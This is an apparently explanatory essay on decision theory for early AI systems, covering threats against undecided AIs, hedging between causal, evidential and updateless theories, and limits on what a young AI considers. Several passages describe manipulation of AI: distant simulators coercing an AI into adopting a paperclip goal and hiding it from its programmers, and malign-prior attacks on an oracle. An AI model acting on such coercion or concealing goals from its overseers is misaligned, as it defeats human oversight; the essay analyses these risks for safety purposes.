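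An AI could try to avoid the argument over defaults by treating a proposal as a threat if the AI does better when others expect it to refuse proposals of that kind, and as an offer if it does better when they expect it to accept. This test correctly classifies the robber's proposal as a threat and the employer's as an offer. But a responder in the ultimatum game does better if others expect it to refuse $1, so the test also classifies a stingy offer as a threat. To apply the test, the AI must work out what others would have done if they had expected something different. Decision theorists disagree about how to reason about that, and the AI has not yet settled the question.

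### Why threatening an undecided AI pays

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would cost her $500 to press and would destroy all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Suppose Alice will press the button if Bob refuses, and let p be her probability that he pays. Her expected gain from the threat is p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $500, which is positive whenever p is above one third. If Bob is an AI that hasn't settled on a decision theory, and Alice thinks he is only 40% likely to pay, she still expects to gain $100, even though she thinks he will probably refuse.

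Bob can discourage her by preparing a counterthreat. He might also have a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 in total, and she gains from threatening only if p is above about 71%. But Bob has to be willing to lose his own $1,000 after the damage is done, so his interim rule has to allow that too.

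Once Alice has made a credible threat, a CDT agent pays $1,000 to avoid losing $10,000. In a one-off case, an EDT agent pays too, on the usual reading, because it already knows about the threat, so refusing is no longer evidence that she won't make one. An updateless agent may refuse, because it considers how its policy would have affected her decision to make the threat. Son-of-CDT, the procedure a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow, may refuse too, but not if Alice studied the AI before the rewrite. If Alice expects reflection to teach an AI to refuse, she gains most by threatening it before it finishes reflecting.

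*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies ways to redirect threats towards something harmless. One of its prompts instructs a language model to ignore weak threats and always give in to highly effective ones. A manufacturer following these instructions would concede nothing to a protester who threatens to stop watering his own houseplants. Anyone who knows the rule can profit from the agent by making a bad enough threat, even though each decision looks sensible on its own.

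### The cost of paying and the cost of refusing

Suppose an AI loses 10 if it pays a threatener and 50 if the threat is carried out. The threatener predicts with 95% accuracy whether the AI would pay, threatens only if it expects payment, and carries out the threat if the AI refuses.

If the AI's policy is to pay, the threatener foresees this 95% of the time and makes the threat, so the AI loses 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. If its policy is to refuse, the threatener wrongly expects payment 5% of the time and makes the threat, so the AI loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average. Refusing is a much better policy. But once a threat arrives, the AI loses 10 by paying and 50 by refusing, so an AI that judges only that choice pays.

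Refusing a threat is better than giving in only if the threatener can predict the AI well. If the threatener predicts with accuracy a, an AI that gives in loses 10a on average and an AI that refuses loses 50(1 − a), so a must be above 5/6 (about 83%) for refusing to be better. When the threatener can barely predict the AI, refusing doesn't deter the threat, and the AI suffers the harm.

It also depends on the threatener caring about the prediction. Now let a share q of threateners threaten everyone and always carry out the threat against those who refuse. The average costs become:

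| Policy | Average cost | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 9.5 + 0.5q | 9.5 | 9.55 | 9.6 |
| Refuse | 2.5 + 47.5q | 2.5 | 7.25 | 12 |

The costs are equal when 47q = 7, so refusing stops being the better policy when q reaches about 0.15.

To keep the benefit of refusing, the AI has to decide using the value of q it had before any threat arrived, as an updateless agent would. At q = 0.1, an AI that refuses receives a threat with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and 0.1 / 0.145, or about 69%, of those threats come from someone who threatens everyone. So if the AI updates q when a threat arrives, it should believe that refusing probably had no chance of preventing the threat. If it therefore pays, the threateners who can predict it will foresee this and threaten it too.

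The interim rule therefore needs a prior over opponents, meaning a probability for each kind of threatener the AI might meet. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the same point about bargaining in general, that a method is effective only relative to some distribution of opponents. Two very capable AIs could settle on different methods because they started with different priors or met different opponents in less important dealings. An AI in its first weeks has few encounters to learn from, and these may be unlike the ones that matter most. Deferral was meant to leave such questions, including how to set a prior, to reflection, but the first threat may come before reflection finishes.

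Better prediction on both sides wouldn't remove the need for a prior. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read and simulate each other perfectly. The victim might be committed to refusing, so the threatener foresees this and makes no threat. But the threatener might instead commit to carrying out the threat, and then the victim foresees that and gives in. Neither outcome is clearly right. As in a commitment race, the side that predicts the other better may even be at a disadvantage. A person could therefore commit to a threat against an AI that predicts people perfectly, even if people can't read the AI's reasoning.

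### An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation

An AI might also give in to a threatener that never contacts it. Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page last updated in 2016, describes an attack that works through the AI's own beliefs:

1. Builders give an AI a goal that refers to the causes of its inputs. For example, it should do what its programmers really want, where its programmers are whoever causes the keystrokes it receives.
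2. A superintelligence in some distant part of the universe runs a million copies of the AI, in simulated surroundings that the AI can't distinguish from the real ones.
3. The AI predicts this. If it gives equal weight to each place it might be, it concludes that its chance of being the real AI is about one in a million.
4. The most probable cause of the keystrokes is now the distant superintelligence, so the AI tries to do what the superintelligence wants.

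The superintelligence would do this if it cared about what happens near the real AI and expected the AI to predict it. In exchange for running some copies, it might gain control of everything the AI would ever control. It would do even better if the AI believed in the copies without the superintelligence ever having to run them. Yudkowsky credits Paul Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion. According to the discussion on Arbital, Nelson suggested that a friendly AI might use simulations in this way to influence a hostile one.

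The simulator can also make an ordinary threat. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes an AI that works out what an imagined paperclip maximiser would do. The AI concludes that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the goal of making paperclips and hides this from its programmers.

Designs that defer to people are also vulnerable to these threats. An AI instructed to use the decision theory its builders would have wanted must identify its builders by reasoning about what caused its code and its inputs. Yudkowsky thinks builders should hesitate over designs in which the AI's beliefs about its surroundings alone could cause a catastrophe. He prefers a check based on a direct input, such as a switch the programmers can press, because a distant superintelligence can't alter the AI's beliefs about whether they have pressed it.

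Keeping causes out of the goal may not be enough. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an oracle, an AI that only predicts future observations. Humans ask it whether their president, ten years on, will approve of having gone to war with aliens or of having given in to their demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that a civilisation could use little compute to simulate only an oracle at this moment, and that such simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans'. They would show the oracle an approving president if it recommended giving in, so it predicts that the president will approve of giving in. An AI that chooses actions by predicting which ones a judge will approve of could make the same mistake.

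The essay's remedy is to weigh each possibility by both its probability and how much depends on the decision. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles and one real one, and the real oracle's decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one's. The real case then has a thousand times the weight of all the simulations combined, so the oracle should advise as if it were real. This works for an AI that cares about how much its decision affects, but the essay has no good answer for a selfish one. Simulators with vast resources might also be able to raise the stakes inside their simulations.

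### Doubts about the simulation argument

The computing power needed to run copies of an AI does little to protect it from threats. According to a reply on Arbital, a superintelligence would need extremely little computing power to simulate an AI from before any great leap in intelligence. If the AI predicts well enough to recognize a bluff, the superintelligence has a reason to actually run the copies.

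Rival simulators should reduce the danger, because one might reward an act that another punishes. But if the AI is 99.9999% sure that it is in a simulation, their incentives have to cancel out almost exactly. Suppose simulators who favour an act run 51% of the simulations, those who oppose it run 49%, and both offer equal rewards. The 2% difference is 20,000 times the weight the AI gives to the real world. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the post's author noted that simulators who fail to coordinate might still have values that push in a common direction.

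Experience might also correct the AI. A commenter on Arbital thought that an AI should learn it isn't in a simulation after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it was. The reply was that the prediction might not be wrong. If a superintelligence really is running a million copies of the AI, and the AI can't distinguish itself from them, it is right to think it is probably one of them, so a process that removes only false beliefs won't help. If the AI was promised a reward for handing over power, it may also learn that the promise was broken only after the power is gone. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* observed that threats can keep working even longer, because an AI that always complies never finds out whether anyone would have punished it.

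Yudkowsky advises that early AIs shouldn't think about distant superintelligences at all. One drawback, according to Arbital, is that this would exclude a question that a capable AI would naturally consider, for instance while wondering why humans have seen no aliens. A commenter, apparently Christiano, thought it futile to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can imagine. It is also unclear how the AI would obey, because it has to follow a line of thought some of the way to recognise that it leads to distant superintelligences, and by then it may have seen the threat. Builders could block the topic from outside, or the AI could rewrite itself to be unable to understand such threats before it looks at the world, but somebody has to decide in advance what to block.

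An AI might instead refuse to do what the simulators want, reasoning, as in the argument for refusing blackmail, that they would only bother to simulate an AI that gives in. An objector under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* replied that the AI needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and the simulators have already influenced those beliefs. The AI takes that influence as facts about how the world probably is and doesn't recognise the simulators as enemies. Another participant argued that CDT gives no protection either. A CDT agent doesn't try to influence distant simulators, but if the agent thinks it is probably inside their simulation, it will do what they reward.

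The attack depends on several untested steps, and the essay with the oracle concedes that probably none of it matters in the real world, at least in the medium term. The attack still gives builders who rely on deferral a reason to be careful about what the AI thinks about while it reflects.

### Refusing every threat

Builders could avoid most of this calculation by giving the AI a simple interim rule never to give in to threats. The rule protects the AI against anyone who can predict its response and wants compliance more than revenge. The AI can follow the rule without a finished decision theory, and others can check fairly easily whether it does. The rule also works better as more agents adopt it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threats are pointless among agents who never give in and are quick to punish extortionists.

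The rule does badly when the threatened harm is very large. In the example above, suppose a carried-out threat costs 5,000 instead of 50, while paying still costs 10. Refusing then costs 0.05 × 5,000 = 250 on average, compared with 9.5 for paying, even if every threatener acts on its predictions. Refusing is better only if the threatener's accuracy is above 99.8%. Builders could let the AI pay when the harm exceeds some limit, but anyone who learned the limit would make threats just above it.

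The protection also assumes that the threatener responds to the AI's policy. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* asks why an agent should be confident of this. The AI has made its own policy unresponsive to others so that they can't exploit it, and threateners may have done the same for the same reason.

Some threats are also legitimate. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Courts threaten fines, and an AI's developers may say that they will shut it down if it breaks their rules. An AI that refused to give in to any threat would defy the police, the courts and its developers. If the developers add an exception for legitimate threats, the AI has to judge which ones are legitimate, and to do that it must again choose a moral baseline.

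Threateners can also disguise threats as warnings. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a negotiator who says he personally is happy with the terms, but can't be sure of controlling his army when it arrives. An AI that refuses threats but heeds warnings would give way to him. Someone could also exploit such an AI by building a weapon that fires automatically, then sincerely warning the AI that nobody can stop it.

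The most serious trouble comes when two parties follow the rule with different baselines. Suppose AIs A and B share a computing centre worth 100 a month. A has used 70% of it for a year and regards that as the default. B regards an equal split as the default. Each says it will cut the other's connection unless it gets its due, which would leave both with 20. Here is how each outcome compares with each AI's own baseline:

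| A's share, B's share | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 0 | −20 |
| 60, 40 | −10 | −10 |
| 50, 50 | −20 | 0 |
| Both cut the connection: 20, 20 | −50 | −30 |

A thinks B is threatening to wreck the centre unless A gives up computing power it already has. B thinks A is holding on to more than its share and threatening anyone who objects. A 60/40 split would leave both far better off than a fight, but each would see it as giving in to an extortionist. If both follow the rule, they fight, although neither meant to extort anything. The AIs with different ideas of a fair share clash in the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AIs able to make credible commitments could lock in such incompatible demands.

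*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes a similar situation between states, the Cold War, as a contest with no clear default that neither superpower could leave or ignore. In that contest, extortion was essentially the same as brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of a shared disaster until the other backs down.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* suggests that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can then adjust their expectations to it. Before anyone threatens their AI, builders could therefore publish the baseline it will use. That would help with agents who haven't yet chosen a baseline, but B in the example above already has, and would treat the announcement as A's opening demand.

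## Acting on several decision theories at once

Bostrom suggested that the interim theory could be a mixture of the AI's guesses about which decision theory is right. William MacAskill has worked out how such a mixture could produce decisions. An AI that uses his method can act without settling whether CDT or EDT is correct. It needs a credence in each theory (how probable it thinks the theory is) and an estimate of how much is at stake according to each.

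### Weighing verdicts by credence and stakes

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, gives the rule as a formula. Let C(D) be the agent's credence in a decision theory D, and let V_D(A) be the expected value of an act A as D calculates it. With theories D1, D2 and so on, the agent takes the act with the highest

C(D1) × V_D1(A) + C(D2) × V_D2(A) + …

MacAskill calls this sum the act's meta expected value. It is a case of expected choiceworthiness, a more general idea that also covers uncertainty about morality. The main rival is My Favourite Theory, under which the agent acts on whichever theory it finds most credible and ignores the others. Christiano's U′ also takes an average, but over the verdicts that one idealised judge might reach.

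In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT favours taking one box by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000, while CDT favours taking both by $1,000. If an AI has credence c in EDT and 1 − c in CDT, and weights each theory's preference by its credence, it takes one box when c × 979,000 is more than (1 − c) × 1,000. This is true when c is above about 0.1%, so an AI that is 99.8% sure of CDT still takes one box.

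If the transparent box holds $900,000 instead of $1,000, taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $900,000 + 0.01 × $1,900,000 = $910,000 under EDT, so EDT's margin for taking one box falls to $80,000. CDT's margin for taking both rises to $900,000. The AI now takes one box only if its credence in EDT is above about 92%.

If the transparent box holds s dollars, one-boxing is better by 980,000 − s dollars under EDT, and two-boxing is better by s dollars under CDT. Weighting these margins by credence in each theory favors one-boxing when credence in EDT is above s / 980,000.

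| Transparent box | EDT's margin for one box | CDT's margin for both | Credence in EDT needed to take one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $980,000 | $0 | Anything above 0% |
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $490,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 | 50% |
| $900,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | 92% |
| $980,000 | $0 | $980,000 | Even 100% gives only a tie |

Under My Favourite Theory, the threshold is 50% regardless of how much the transparent box holds. The two rules therefore differ most when much more is at stake according to one theory than according to the other.

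*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, uses the first and last rows to argue for hedging. In the last row, the two choices are equally good according to EDT, but taking one box risks $980,000 according to CDT. Taking both boxes therefore seems clearly right, even for someone who is 90% sure of EDT. In the first row, the choices are equally good according to CDT, and the same reasoning favours one box for someone who is 90% sure of CDT. Neither theory alone supports both answers.

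Hedging can also recommend an act that is a mistake according to every theory. MacAskill imagines an agent playing two games at once against a perfect predictor. In the first, a million lives are at stake according to EDT, but only a stick of gum according to CDT. In the second, the stakes are reversed. EDT recommends taking one box in both games, and CDT recommends taking two in both. The hedging agent takes one box in the first game and two in the second, because whichever theory is right, it gives up only a stick of gum.

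*Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) uses this approach to defend CDT. A credence of 1% or 2% in EDT is enough to explain why many people feel drawn to one box in the standard problem. When MacAskill balances the stakes, with $10 in the transparent box and $20 or nothing in the opaque one, he feels almost no inclination to take only one. The same idea could improve tests of language models. A model that takes one box in the standard problem may follow EDT, or it may be hedging because it has a small credence in EDT. If the transparent box holds $900,000, a model that follows EDT still takes one box, while most models that hedge take both.

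### What reflection is worth

An AI that hedges can also estimate how much reflection is worth. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book, delivered from the distant future for $5, that proves which decision theory is correct. An agent following EDT alone wouldn't buy it, since it would take one box anyway, and an agent following CDT alone wouldn't buy it either. An agent that is unsure has a reason to buy it, because it may learn that it was about to make a mistake.

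Suppose an AI facing the standard Newcomb's problem has 50% credence in each theory. Without the book, it takes one box. The book has a 50% chance of proving CDT correct, in which case the AI switches to taking both boxes and gains $1,000 by the correct standard. The book is therefore worth up to $500 to the AI. As long as the AI's credence in EDT isn't zero, hedging removes the earlier worry that a CDT agent might refuse to study a defence of EDT in case it was persuaded.

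### The wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* extends this reasoning to agents who care about outcomes everywhere. Its main example is Moral Newcomb, in which a transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and an opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours one box by 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 lives, and CDT favours both by one life. The argument has three premises:

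1. Intelligent and well-informed experts disagree about decision theory, so an agent should have at least some credence in EDT.
2. The universe is probably very large and contains many agents who reason much as this one does. The agent's choice is evidence of theirs but doesn't cause them. Their choices therefore increase what is at stake for EDT and leave CDT's stakes unchanged.
3. An agent who is uncertain between theories should hedge. If the stakes are much higher on one theory and the credences aren't very different, the agent should do what that theory recommends.

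MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruistic agent should usually act as EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They say the same of other theories that account for correlations between agents' decisions, such as FDT.

If N agents, including the AI, face Moral Newcomb and all make the same choice, EDT favors one-boxing by 8.8 × N lives, while CDT still favors two-boxing by one life. The AI takes one box if its credence in EDT is above 1 / (1 + 8.8N).

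| Agents who choose alike | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 12 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% |

The correlation can be weak. Suppose the AI has 1% credence in EDT, and choosing one box raises the probability that each other agent does the same by only one percentage point. By the paper's calculation, 1,025 such agents are enough. The paper cites Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives, and describes its own figures as conservative.

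The second premise depends on what the AI values. If its only goal is to earn money for its owner, the winnings of distant agents don't count, and EDT's stakes don't change. Two AIs with the same hedging rule could therefore choose differently in the same game if one has a narrow goal and the other an altruistic one.

The wager also changes the value of the book. Suppose the AI is 50% sure of each theory and cares equally about money wherever it ends up. It expects N agents to make the same choices it does in the standard Newcomb's problem, including whether to buy the book. If CDT is correct, buying gains $995. If EDT is correct, all N agents pay $5 to learn that they should do what they were going to do anyway. The AI buys only if 995 is more than 5N, so with 200 such agents it declines. An interim rule meant to protect the AI while it reflects could therefore lead it to stop reflecting.

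### Putting the theories on one scale

The formula adds EDT's scores to CDT's, which makes sense only if both use the same units. Finding common units is a serious problem for moral theories. An agent unsure whether killing one person to save five is right has no obvious way to compare how bad killing is on one theory with how good saving lives is on another.

MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are much easier to compare than moral theories. Causal and evidential decision theory both multiply the value V of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. They disagree only about which probability to use, so both can use the same V.

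A critic might object that this choice of scale favours EDT unfairly, as a similar choice seems to favour total over average utilitarianism. If those two theories count a benefit equally in a world with one person, the stakes for total utilitarianism are a million times higher in a world with a million people, so it nearly always outweighs average utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which correlation lowers EDT's stakes. An agent plays for charity, with $10,000 in one box and $20,000 or nothing in the other. Its evil twin plays for half the amounts, always makes the same choice, and gives the winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. CDT's margin is still $10,000, but EDT's falls from $9,600 to $4,800.

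The reply shows that the scale doesn't always favour EDT, but it does in the cases that MacAskill and colleagues expect to be common, and the wager depends on that. Builders who disliked this could rescale the scores in each choice so that every theory's best and worst options were one point apart. But when there are only two options, each theory then has a margin of one point, and the AI does what theories with more than half its credence recommend. With only CDT and EDT to weigh, this is the same as My Favourite Theory, and the AI would no longer take stakes into account.

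A theory may also leave some options unscored, as might happen if it depends on when two programs count as copies of each other, which nobody has fully explained. The formula then lacks an expected value it needs, even if the agent has very little credence in the theory. MacAskill discusses a parallel difficulty with moral nihilism, on which no act is better than any other. He proposes first working out which acts each theory permits, and then weighing the theories. Someone who is 99% sure that they should save a billion lives, and 1% sure that both saving and not saving are permissible, can then save them.

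### Very small credences

The third premise applies when the credences "aren't very different", but the formula also covers credences that are far apart. If the universe is infinite, the wager favors EDT at any credence in EDT above zero. MacAskill and colleagues use a principle that compares two acts within larger and larger regions of space and time around the agent. If one act has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size, it is the better act. Larger regions contain more correlated agents, so EDT's stakes grow without limit while CDT's stay the same. Beyond some size, the act EDT recommends therefore has the higher expected value, however small the credence in EDT.

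As the paper acknowledges, the principle has the odd implication that moving people to different places can reverse which act is better, even if it makes no one better or worse off. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to be able to compare most infinite worlds will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

EDT isn't the only theory that could win in this way, which is a problem for an interim rule. A one-in-a-billion credence in a theory that nobody has examined closely could overrule both CDT and EDT in Moral Newcomb if that theory put a trillion lives at stake, just as a tiny chance of a huge score could dominate Christiano's rule. An AI that is still reflecting will think of many odd theories and can't yet rule them out. Someone who wanted to influence the AI could also invent one. Builders could set a minimum credence below which the AI ignores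 a theory, but a minimum of 0.1% would exclude EDT from some of the choices in which the wager depends on it.

The post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* argues for giving EDT no credence, using XOR Blackmail as its example. A truthful predictor writes to a homeowner that exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay $1,000 after reading the letter. On the usual reading, EDT recommends paying because paying is evidence that there are no termites, though it has no effect on whether there are any. A commenter objected that such a strict test might leave every theory with no credence unless it was limited to fair problems. The post's author thought XOR Blackmail was fair, but granted that calling EDT's answer wrong relies on intuition. Even if the post's argument against EDT succeeded, the wager would still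 work for FDT, which recommends not paying.

### Agents who choose the opposite

The second premise also assumes that the AI's choice is mostly evidence that others will choose the same. But some agents may tend to take both boxes when the AI takes one. If these agents were as numerous as those who choose as the AI does, the two groups would cancel out and EDT would favor neither option, so CDT would determine the AI's choice. If they were more numerous, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, because that would be evidence that most other agents take one.

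MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. They think an agent with no special reason to consider itself unusual should expect more agents to resemble it than to do the opposite. This supports the claim that EDT's stakes are large, but an AI also has to know which act EDT recommends. Suppose a million agents choose as the AI does and 990,000 choose the opposite. The net effect is that of 10,000 like-minded agents, or 88,000 lives in favour of taking one box. If 1,010,000 chose the opposite, the net effect would be 88,000 lives in favour of taking both. The choice of an AI with little evidence about distant agents could therefore depend on a difference of one or two per cent in a number it had mostly guessed.

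### The rule for combining rules

The formula is itself a decision rule, and the AI can doubt it too. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* treats how to score a gamble as separate from the dispute between CDT and EDT. The usual answer is to take the expected value, but some people would give extra weight to bad outcomes. An AI that is unsure how to weigh its theories seems to need a third rule to choose between ways of weighing them, and a fourth to choose the third. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress "a major challenge" and assume for their purposes that it has a solution.

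The problem already appears when the AI asks whether its credences should depend on its own act. In MacAskill's example, Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. Taking one box is worth 2 million lives on both theories, while taking both boxes is worth 1 million on EDT and 3 million on CDT. Weighted by her credences, taking both boxes is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million, so she should take one box.

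But Sophie thinks that she is typical, and that what typical people do in such games is good evidence of which theory is correct. If she takes both boxes, her credence in CDT will rise to 60%, and taking both will score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million. So a causal version of the formula recommends one box, while an evidential version recommends both. MacAskill thinks such cases are very rare for people. They may be less rare for an AI that defers, because it has reason to treat its present judgment as evidence of what its reflection will conclude.

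Philip Trammell showed in 2019 that the regress can sometimes lead to a definite answer. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. An agent gives 50% credence to scoring acts by their expected value, and 50% to a cautious rule that averages the expected value with the worst case. The first rule scores the act at 0.5 and the second at 0.25. The agent is also unsure how to combine these two scores, so it applies the same two rules to them, and then to the results:

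| Level | Expected value | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The scores converge on one third, so the agent can value the act at one third without ever being certain which rule is correct. Trammell proved that the scores always converge on a single value if the agent considers a finite number of rules and four conditions hold. Every rule must give an answer in every case, and small changes in the scores must change that answer only slightly. The same rule must be correct at every level. Whenever the scores at one level differ, the agent's final value for the act must lie strictly between the highest and the lowest.

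The last condition excludes some rules that an AI might take seriously. One scores every act by its worst case. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in this rule at every level and 99% in expected value. An act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. Expected value scores the act at 0.99, then at about 0.98, and so on towards zero. After 917 levels, the act ranks below a certain gain of 0.0001. My Favourite Theory also breaks the condition, because given two scores it picks one of them, and MacAskill and colleagues say that nobody should give it zero credence.

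Trammell's proof also assumes that the agent's act is not evidence about the state of the world, which sets aside the difference between CDT and EDT, the dispute that matters most here. MacAskill described a case in which the ranking of two acts reverses at every level, without end. Trammell replied that the reversal comes from rescaling the scores between levels, which his approach doesn't allow.

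Tarsney (2024) argues in *Metanormative regress* that the regress forces philosophers to accept at least one norm that applies to every agent, whatever the agent believes. The builders of an AI have to do something similar in practice, because a program must at some point stop weighing rules and act. They can stop the regress at any level, but they must choose the rule used there without waiting for the AI to finish reflecting.

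### Weighing again after learning something

CDT and EDT evaluate single acts, while updateless theories evaluate whole policies. *Coherent Care* argues against the view that the two kinds of theory are answers to different questions. If that view were right, the theories wouldn't disagree and there would be nothing to hedge over, so an AI that hedges between them has to treat them as rivals.

Acting on several decision theories at once sometimes works well. When Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails, CDT and EDT favour refusing by $100, and an updateless theory favours paying by $4,950. An AI that weights these margins by its credence in each theory will pay if its credence in the updateless theory is above about 2%.

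The AI does worse in the threat case from the previous section. There, a policy of refusing cost it 2.5 on average and a policy of paying cost 9.5, so all three theories favour refusing if the AI chooses its policy before the threatener makes its prediction. Suppose the AI plans to refuse but keeps weighing its theories as it learns more, and then receives a threat. Paying now costs 10 and refusing costs 50, so CDT and EDT favour paying by 40, while the updateless theory still favours refusing by 7. The AI pays unless its credence in the updateless theory is above 40/47, or about 85%. The threatener can foresee this, so it makes the threat. By weighing the theories again, the AI has abandoned a policy that all of them had recommended, and its average cost rises from 2.5 to 9.5.

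LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this kind of conflict between earlier and later preferences dynamic inconsistency, and compares it to a person who would be as happy with $100 in a week as with $200 in two weeks, but would much prefer the $200 if both dates were a year further away. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* defends the later preference when no uncertainty remains. Under its principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who knows all the relevant facts and what each act will bring should take the act that brings the most.

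The AI could avoid the inconsistency by applying the formula once, to policies, and keeping to the result. But an AI with only a 1% credence in updateless theories would then behave in this respect as if it were certain of them. It would also keep a policy based on the credences it had before most of its reflection, unless it could revise the policy as it became aware of more possibilities.

Margins are also harder to compare here. If an emergency has a one in a thousand chance of happening, and one act in it is $1,000 better than another, CDT's margin is $1,000 once the emergency has happened. An updateless theory scores the policy from the start, so its margin is only $1, even though the two theories don't disagree about anything. The AI could put the margins on the same scale by dividing the updateless one by the probability of the emergency.

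That correction breaks down when the probability depends on the policy. In MacAskill's case of the bomb and the glitter, an agent that would choose the right-hand box will almost certainly see a bomb in the left-hand one. An agent with a policy of always choosing left sees a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times. Suppose burning to death is a million times as bad as cleaning up the glitter. CDT and EDT favour the right-hand box by about a million cleanings, and the updateless theory favours the left by about one. If the AI uses the probability of seeing a bomb under the right-hand policy, it chooses right and escapes unless it is more than 99.9999% sure of the updateless theory. If it uses the probability under the left-hand policy, it chooses left and burns even when its credence in the updateless theory is only one in a hundred trillion. Giving every theory the same V doesn't settle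 which probability to use.

### Uncertainty about how to form beliefs

The formula also treats the AI's probabilities as given. DiGiovanni pointed out in 2025 that an agent may be unsure how it ought to form them, a problem he considers especially neglected. He contrasts objective Bayesianism, which sets strict requirements for rational starting probabilities, with subjective Bayesianism, which allows many different ones. His example is a kind of cooperation in which an agent helps distant strangers because its choice is evidence that similar agents will help in return. The action the agent should take might be very different depending on which of the two views it used to form its beliefs.

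This difficulty affects the wager directly, because the wager depends on how many correlated agents exist and how many choose the opposite. Suppose one way of forming beliefs leads an AI to expect a million more agents who choose as it does than who choose the opposite, and another leads it to expect a million fewer. EDT then recommends taking one box under the first set of beliefs and both boxes under the second, with 8.8 million lives at stake each time. To average the two recommendations, the AI needs a probability that each way of forming beliefs is correct. DiGiovanni thinks using either of them to set that probability would beg the question, and any third method would be open to the same doubt.

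## Restricting what the AI does until it has reflected

An AI that hedges has to assign credences to theories it has barely examined, and a tiny credence in a strange theory can determine its decisions. Builders could instead limit what the AI does, or what it thinks about, until it has reflected further. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai have each suggested such a limit, and another came from an online discussion of decision theory.

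### A simple theory that the AI later replaces

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that builders could restrict a young AI's rationality by starting it with a simplified decision theory that ignores esoteric considerations. The AI would switch to a more advanced theory once it met certain criteria.

Under this rule the AI may pay suppliers, run experiments and weigh ordinary risks. It must not act on the possibility that a distant superintelligence is simulating it, or on a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous reward. The restriction protects the AI against simulators, who gain nothing by running copies of an AI that ignores them.

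The rule depends on builders being able to say in advance which situations are esoteric, but many situations that are exotic for a person are routine for an AI. A company may run thousands of copies of one model and have two of them negotiate with each other. A computer owner may read an AI customer's code as an ordinary precaution, though this is comparable to a landlord reading a tenant's mind. If the builders class such cases as esoteric, the AI will fall back on its simple theory in dealings it may have every day, and if that theory is a simple form of CDT, it will defect against its own copies.

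The outcome also depends heavily on the criteria for replacing the AI's decision theory. If the AI may switch as soon as it expects a new theory to have better effects, a CDT agent will switch to Son-of-CDT.

### A bounded system that cannot rewrite itself

Yudkowsky described a narrower system in his 2018 exchange with Cohen. He thought the first very capable AI should carry out one limited task, chosen so that an unaligned AI built three months later would not destroy the world. CDT might be good enough for this if the system had three properties:

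- It thinks only about things that are near in space, time and probability.
- It isn't superintelligent in every field.
- It can't freely modify itself, so it keeps the other two properties.

An AI restricted this way could design a machine or run a laboratory, but it couldn't consider what distant agents might want from it or build whatever successor it liked. It also couldn't commit itself to paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, so people would have to make that commitment for it, for example by signing a contract on its behalf.

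The limits can also cause errors. An AI that ignores everything more than twelve months away will take a loan with a ruinous repayment due in month thirteen. An AI that ignores risks below one in a million will accept an action with a one in two million chance of a fatal accident. If it takes a million such actions, the chance of at least one accident is about 39%. To prevent this, builders would have to apply the limit to the AI's whole course of action, which is harder to define than a single act.

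Yudkowsky thought the builders of this system would still need to study decision theory, because they should understand the more sophisticated theory, LDT, to know which thoughts a CDT system must avoid. Similarly, he would trust a programmer who chose a simple sorting method after understanding the complicated one and rejecting it, but not one who chose the simple method because it was the best they could grasp.

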